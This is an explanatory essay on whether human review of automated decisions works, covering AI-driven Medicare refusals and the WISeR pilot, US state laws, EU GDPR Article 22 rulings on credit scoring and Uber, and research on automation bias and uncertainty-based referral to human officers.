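Suppose a share *a* of refused patients appeal, and a share *r* of those who appeal win. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of refusals that were wrong is at least *a·r*, if everyone who didn't appeal was rightly refused, and at most 1 − *a*(1 − *r*), if all of them were wrongly refused. The table applies this to 10,000 refusals. The figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023 come from HEALTH CARE un-covered, and the figures for Cigna come from a letter by a congressional committee chair that ProPublica reported.

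| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed | Fewest wrong refusals | Most wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 20 | 18 | 18 | 9,998 |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 1,200 | 960 | 960 | 9,760 |
| Cigna Medicare Advantage | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 9,600 |

So the alleged figures are compatible with almost any error rate. The true rate may be well below 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, which would tend to make the 90% figure too low. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sent a missing document, in which case the refusal may have been reasonable at the time. Even a perfect count of wrong refusals would leave out patients whose forecasts caused no dispute.

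High reversal rates aren't unique to this tool either. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals of nursing-home stays ended in approval, and the figure was 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed. The Minnesota court cites a Senate report with stronger evidence of a change at UnitedHealth. The report found that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but that increase doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

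Independent clinicians could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about 5 percentage points by re-examining a random sample of 400, whether or not the patients had appealed.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups.

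Texas bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. California's wording best addresses the missing patient file in PxDx, and Arizona's best addresses the signing of refusals in batches. Neither law sets a minimum review time or requires a test of whether reviewers can spot a wrong refusal.

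State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law generally stops states from regulating employers' self-funded plans, and federal Medicare law can block state-law claims against Medicare Advantage plans, as in the Minnesota ruling. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges extended to the insurance rules, patients might have to rely on what their plan documents promise, as Lokken's family does.

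### WISeR: a clinician confirms the refusal

The federal government has adopted the one-sided check in its own programme. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation, but in January 2026 a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced it for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These services include knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to screen requests. A doctor can skip prior authorisation, but a clinician then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

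*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a "human clinician with relevant clinical expertise" to review every refusal. The reviewer applies Medicare's existing coverage criteria to the records the doctor has sent, such as visit notes, scans and earlier treatments. Companies normally have three days to answer a request. If it is refused, the doctor can resubmit it as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with a clinician.

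CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the reviewer's task as "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". "Confirm" is an unfortunate verb, because a reviewer who has to confirm a refusal starts from the machine's answer, which is when automation bias is most harmful. A company could instead show its reviewers some requests without the software's recommendation and see whether they refuse as many.

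The larger problem is how the companies are paid. They earn a share of what Medicare saves, and they employ the clinicians who review the refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that the share is up to 25% and that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS has tried to counter this. A company gets one payment per patient for each service, bears the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's payments for inaccuracy or expel it.

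Whether that is enough depends on how often anyone catches a wrong refusal. Let *g* be what the company earns from a refusal, *r* the chance that a wrong one is overturned, *a* the chance that an audit catches it, and *F* the penalty. Leaving aside the cost of resubmissions, a wrong refusal is unprofitable only if

*a·F* > (1 − *r*)·*g*

If a company earned $400 per refusal, half of the wrong ones were overturned and audits caught 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $4,000 for each wrong refusal caught to make wrong refusals unprofitable. (These figures are invented.) Taking back the $400 wouldn't be enough. A cut to all of a company's payments might be, so CMS's audits matter more than the right to appeal. Paying a flat fee per review would remove the financial incentive to refuse, but also the incentive to look hard for waste.

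### Early results

Use of the services fell quickly. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes Neprash and Barnett's comparison of the six states with the rest of the country. From January to June, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other WISeR services by 19.5%, relative to the other states. Neprash said the researchers couldn't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

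Some of that fall may come from doctors who stopped proposing the procedures because of the paperwork. Having a clinician review refusals can't protect these doctors' patients, because no request was made.

In Texas, WISeR approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, an association of sleep doctors. The 92% approval rate of Medicare Advantage plans nationally is a poor comparison, because CMS chose WISeR's services for their history of waste. Of every 100 requests, 38 failed at first and 22 of those later succeeded, so the later review had a real effect, even if some of the change came from better paperwork. More than a fifth of the patients therefore had to wait for care that met the criteria.

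The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and refusals, along with reports of harm to patients. EFF is a critic of the programme, but CMS was also concerned. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. The letters cover only the first three months, when start-up problems were likely, and they show that somebody at CMS was checking.

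HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that a veteran in Washington state who couldn't walk because of back pain was refused a steroid injection after three weeks, then approved for it four weeks later. CMS's rules exclude services that are dangerous to delay from the pilot, but a seven-week wait in severe pain evidently didn't count as dangerous. The newsletter also reports that CMS plans to add cancer services and air ambulances, for which a three-day answer could be far too slow.

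Congress has so far left the pilot in place. A party-line Senate vote in July 2026 defeated an attempt to end it, according to Olsen (2026), *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

### The case for refusing more

Insurers and CMS can point to real waste. Average Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of the total, though that includes payments whose only problem was missing documents. Everyone who pays premiums or taxes shares those costs. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, argued that reviewing every refusal by hand would add administrative expense and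 require many more doctors.

His argument is strongest for cheap, routine claims, but the insurer can avoid the expense of reviewing those by paying them. Even an hour of a doctor's time is a small part of the price of a $21,200 skin substitute, so cost doesn't justify signing a refusal quickly. The argument about speed doesn't count against the check, because software can still approve a straightforward request in seconds.

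None of the published rules requires evidence that reviewers would notice a wrong refusal. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' worry that busy clinicians will defer to the AI. CMS could test this by adding requests that clearly meet the criteria to the queue, marked by the software for refusal, and publishing how many each company's clinicians approve. A company whose clinicians approved 19 in 20 would have a good answer to its critics, but one whose clinicians approved 1 in 20 would have only nominal review, however long they spent on each case.

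## Credit scores and official decisions: the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader than the American state insurance laws, which protect patients against one kind of refusal. It covers automated decisions about people in nearly every field, including credit, employment and public benefits. It applies no matter how accurate the software is, so an organisation can't avoid it by showing that human reviewers add errors.

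### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or affects them "similarly significantly". Ending someone's contract is a legal effect. The preamble's examples of significant effects include automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human involvement. A film recommendation would rarely qualify.

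An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide similar safeguards. Further limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

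A human can therefore take part at two points. If someone takes a real part in the decision before it is made, Article 22 doesn't apply. If nobody does, and one of the exceptions allows the automation, the affected person can generally ask for a human afterwards. The first rule gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything, like the insurance doctors who signed refusals in batches. If courts accepted such a review, people would lose their right to a real one.

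### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to the legal forum Verfassungsblog (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), began when a lender turned down a German woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

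If the Court had accepted that argument, the woman would have had nobody to ask how her score was calculated. The agency knew, but it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank that made the decision generally wouldn't know.

The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. It found the effect significant because, according to the German court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The agency then needs one of the article's exceptions, and the Court left the German court to check whether German law provided a valid one. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

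The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing a bank employee between the score and the customer. But the Court didn't define "draws strongly", and the share of low-scoring applicants who are refused is an imperfect measure of it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. Many of them may also have low incomes and large debts, which a careful loan officer would have noticed anyway. The bank could have its officers decide a sample of these applications without seeing the score. If they refused 95 of 100, the score would be making little difference. If they refused only 60, it would account for more than a third of the refusals.

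The ruling also makes an agency's legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores. One bank might follow a score blindly while another treats the same score as one fact among many. An agency could require its customers to consider other information, but it would then have to find out whether they do.

The same reasoning may apply well beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner pointed out on the day of the judgment that AI systems often prepare decisions much as credit agencies do. The reasoning could well cover software that ranks job applicants for a manager. It could also cover a forecast like nH Predict's, if a European insurer's staff had to follow it closely.

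### Dun & Bradstreet: knowing what to contest

A right to contest a score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what produced it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good.

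An expert for the Vienna court thought the woman who was scored needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check that the agency had applied the same rule to everyone. The CJEU chose a more practical standard, requiring the agency to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

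The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, suggests telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. For example, an agency might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for five, she knows what to correct. This helps much less if the decisive fact is her age, which she cannot change or dispute.

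A simple explanation can also be false, and the customer in Vienna had good reason to suspect that hers was. She couldn't check it because the agency kept its formula secret. The Court ruled that an agency claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see. Austria therefore couldn't keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. The regulator or judge can then compare the explanation with the real calculation, though an unexplained refusal of a €10 contract will seldom reach them.

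Nobody asked the CJEU whether losing such a contract is a significant effect, so the case offers little guidance on how small an effect can be and still count as significant. It does suggest that a human reviewer needs to see more than the result, because an employee who can see only that a score was "insufficient" can do little more than repeat that to the customer.

### Uber: two reviewers and no conversation

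Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers and deactivated an account only after two members of its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Two people who read the same software report without talking to the driver are likely to make the same mistakes, so requiring both to agree is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

Four Uber drivers challenged their deactivation in Amsterdam and lost on this point at first, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Uber's protocols required the team to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. However, Uber couldn't show how the team had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom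 the team had judged on the basis of a conversation after a temporary block.

The barrister Jacob Turner (2023) quotes the court's finding that such reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions about those three drivers counted as solely automated. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

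An interview is useful evidence of meaningful human review because it can bring in facts the software never had. But an interviewer can still approve the deactivation without considering what the driver said. Uber would have had stronger evidence if it had recorded how many flagged drivers its team cleared. Even then, a low number wouldn't prove that the review was nominal, because the software might rarely be wrong.

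BDK Advokati concludes from the case that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This matches the guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises philosophical work that also requires the overseer to be in a fit state to do the job and motivated to do it properly. A lack of motivation is much harder to prove than a lack of authority, which a court can check in a job description.

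The Dutch data protection authority later examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, after complaints by 171 drivers in France. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the authority found no meaningful human involvement when the software deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, its test was whether a human review could actually change the outcome.

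Toby Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR so far. Uber has since changed its practices and has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and pointing out that its policies include human reviews. The appeal may clarify how much evidence a company needs to show that such reviews are real.

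### Three ways to decide who gets a human

Courts usually examine a human review after someone has lost a loan or a job, but legislators can specify in advance which decisions need a person. The UK, Canada and the EU's AI Act all do this according to the interests at stake, though they give the person different tasks. The interests at stake are also the first of Japan's criteria.

**The UK** changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that British companies can now justify automated decisions by their "legitimate interests", which EU law doesn't allow. But they have to tell people about the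 decisions and offer a way to contest them, including human review. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more restricted.

This moves human review from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who ask. In an invented example, a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 600 of them wrongly, and its reviewers correct 60% of the wrong refusals they see. If they reviewed every refusal, they would correct 360, or one for every 28 reviews. If only 5% of the wrongly refused applicants and 2% of the others contested the decision, the reviewers would handle 218 cases and correct 18, or one for every 12 reviews. Reviewing on request corrects more errors per review, but it leaves 582 people wrongly refused instead of 240.

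Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, applies to federal departments. A department fills in a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, based on how seriously the system could affect people's rights, health or economic interests and how hard the effects would be to reverse. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper levels.

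Reversibility is a sensible criterion because a later review helps only if the harm can still be undone. However, the level is set for a whole system, even though its decisions can affect people differently. A delay in a small payment may be brief and reversible for most recipients, but it could cause one of them to lose a flat. Departments also answer the questionnaire about their own systems. Even when a human makes the final decision, they may just accept the software's recommendation.

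The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

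Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. The main exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two people normally have to confirm a match separately. Legislators have postponed the duties for the listed uses until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how regulators will judge whether oversight works.

| Rule | What calls for a human | What the human does | Main weakness |
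|---|---|---|---|
| UK data law | A significant automated decision that someone contests | Reviews it afterwards | Many people won't ask |
| Canada's directive | A high impact level for the whole system | Makes the final decision | The decision may only repeat the software's |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A use on the high-risk list | Monitors the system and can override it | Individual cases may get no human review |

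The European Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would turn the right into a list of situations in which organisations may automate a decision. More importantly, a company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. Regulators now expect a company to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, so a bank with enough loan officers may find it hard to show that it needs software to decide alone. The proposal would remove that obstacle. Customers could still ask for a human afterwards, so the EU would move closer to the British model and depend more on people knowing their rights.

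### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Each of these rules can require a human even where the software is more accurate, so their defenders need a reason beyond reducing errors.

One argument for a human decision is that people deserve reasons they can argue with. Suppose a woman loses her disability benefit because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She can explain this to an official, who can ask questions, accept that the rule leads to an absurd result here, and make an exception. Japan's fairness principle similarly suggests human involvement where a decision needs reasons that people can accept.

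Another argument, from **dignity**, is that when a state cuts off someone's income, a person should take responsibility for the decision, even if that person would reach the same result as the AI. The third concerns **the individual case**. As the CJEU explains in the SCHUFA judgment, scoring assumes that someone will behave like other people with similar characteristics. An applicant may reasonably object that she will not behave as they did.

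The law professor Aziz Huq examined such arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found that none of them justifies a general right. He proposed instead a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Human officials also generalise from earlier cases. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from a certain street is judging them by a crude rule that nobody has recorded, and the reasons an official gives may not be their actual reasons. A machine can at least apply the same rule to everyone, and an auditor can test it on thousands of cases.

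A score is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual outcomes. For example, about 20% of applicants with a 20% predicted risk of default should default. But a score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for one group. In an invented example, 1,000 applicants have a predicted risk of 20%, and 200 of them default. Of the 900 in the majority group, 195 default, which is about 22%. Of the 100 in a minority group, only 5 do. The score overstates the minority's risk fourfold, even though it is accurate for the 1,000 applicants as a whole. Huq's right would therefore protect minorities only if it also required calibration within each group.

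Huq's argument is most persuasive where the decision is mainly a prediction, as with a small loan. An applicant who will probably repay gains more from accurate refusals than from a conversation with a biased officer. The argument is weaker in the benefit case, where the official has to judge whether a stay in hospital excuses a missed appointment. That judgement isn't a prediction, and calibration is meaningless for it unless people first agree on the right answer.

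His right would also be hard for one person to use, because a customer can't tell from her own refusal whether a score is calibrated. A regulator or a consumer group would have to test it. Even a well-calibrated score gives the wrong result for someone whose file contains another person's debts. A company could correct the data and run the software again without a human making the credit decision, but somebody would still have to accept that the file is wrong. A borrower has good reason to want both the right to contest a decision and the right to a tested machine, because they protect against different failures.

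### Can officials do what the rules ask?

A right to a human decision does little good if the human can't judge the case. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore fail to help, and they also do harm by making faulty software look acceptable. An agency can promise that an official will catch the software's errors, then blame the official for missing them.

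Gaube and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The British and Canadian rules are both open to this criticism, because they require a person's involvement but their central tests don't require evidence that the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. There were only four workshops and no student's grade was at stake, but many officials with a daily quota would recognise the task.

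The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Software shows hotline staff a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. Because of a technical fault, the software had calculated some scores from wrong inputs. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared how staff had responded to correct and incorrect ones.

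Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This shows that officials don't always defer to a machine. The evidence is more convincing than that from most laboratory studies, because the staff were doing their real job and nobody had told them to expect errors.

It doesn't show that their overrides reduced errors overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and staff reject 40% of the wrong scores and 25% of the right ones. They would reject 20 wrong scores and about 238 right ones. By the earlier arithmetic, this check would reduce errors only if more than 38% of the scores were wrong. That test is too strict for hotline staff, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction from records. If a caller has just described an injury that isn't in the records, staff may be right to reject the score.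 To find out whether overrides reduced errors, researchers would need to know what later happened to the children, including those whom nobody investigated.

Green's criticism can be reconciled with the hotline study because the hotline staff had their own information from the call and the power to disagree. Uber's reviewers apparently never spoke to three of the drivers, and an official who sees only a score and a button is in no better position. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their proposed oversight works before the public reviews the plan. Agencies could get that evidence by planting errors, as suggested for Medicare's reviewers. Many offices might find that the software isn't fit to use, even with human oversight.

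### Who is sent to a human

An agency that can't afford to have someone examine every case might send only the uncertain ones to an official. In credit, this can divide applicants in ways the lender never intended. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem under British law.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives an applicant a probability *p* of defaulting, the entropy in bits is

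*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of a prediction measures the model's uncertainty. It is 1 bit when the predicted risk *p* is 50% and falls to 0 as the model becomes certain either way. A lender that sets the limit for automated decisions at 0.8 bits would send everyone with a predicted risk between about 24% and 76% to a loan officer, who doesn't see the model's prediction. Sargeant and colleagues call this arrangement selective abstention.

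The limit is the same for everyone, but past discrimination and thin records can make predictions more uncertain for some groups. In this invented example, the model is uncertain about 10% of applicants with long credit histories and 40% of those with short ones. It is wrong in 5% of the cases where it is confident and 30% of those where it is uncertain. A careful officer is wrong in 20% of the uncertain cases, and a rushed one in 35%.

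| Per 1,000 applicants | Sent to an officer | Errors, model alone | Errors with a careful officer | Errors with a rushed officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 100 | 75 | 65 | 80 |
| Short credit history | 400 | 150 | 110 | 170 |

A careful officer narrows the gap between the groups from 75 errors to 45, while a rushed one widens it to 90. In either case, four times as many people with short histories wait for an answer and depend on which officer they get. Human intervention, which Article 22 treats as a protection, may therefore put these applicants at a disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a difference in procedure can count as a detriment under the UK's Equality Act 2010, though they don't claim that machine decisions are better or that waiting for a human is always bad.

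A lender will also struggle to find out which kind of officer it has. Many cancers missed at breast screening are eventually found, but a lender can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many default. That would cost money, and some of those borrowers would end up with debts they can't pay.

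People with unusual histories could get too little human attention as well as too much. If only 5% of all borrowers default, a model with little relevant information about an applicant may simply predict a 5% risk. The entropy is then about 0.29 bits, well below the limit, so the prediction counts as confident and no officer reviews the case. A lender would need a separate test for applicants unlike those in its data, as a hospital does for unfamiliar scans.

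Sargeant and colleagues prefer an alternative they call selective friction, where the officer always sees the prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They consider it easier to justify under the Equality Act because it doesn't withhold information from the officer more often for some groups than for others. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether this leads to better decisions. The traffic lights in the ChatGPT trial raised doctors' scores, but a loan officer may treat a yellow flag as a reason to refuse. A group that gets more flags because the model has little data on it would then be refused credit more often.

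Entropy is also the same for a 30% risk and a 70% risk, so it doesn't show which way the decision goes. A lender could send only the uncertain refusals to an officer and let the uncertain approvals stand. That would spare many applicants the wait and, as with insurance, concentrate officers' time on decisions that take something away. The lender should still compare how often it reviews each group and how often the review changes the result, because an officer handling one file at a time wouldn't notice a difference between groups.
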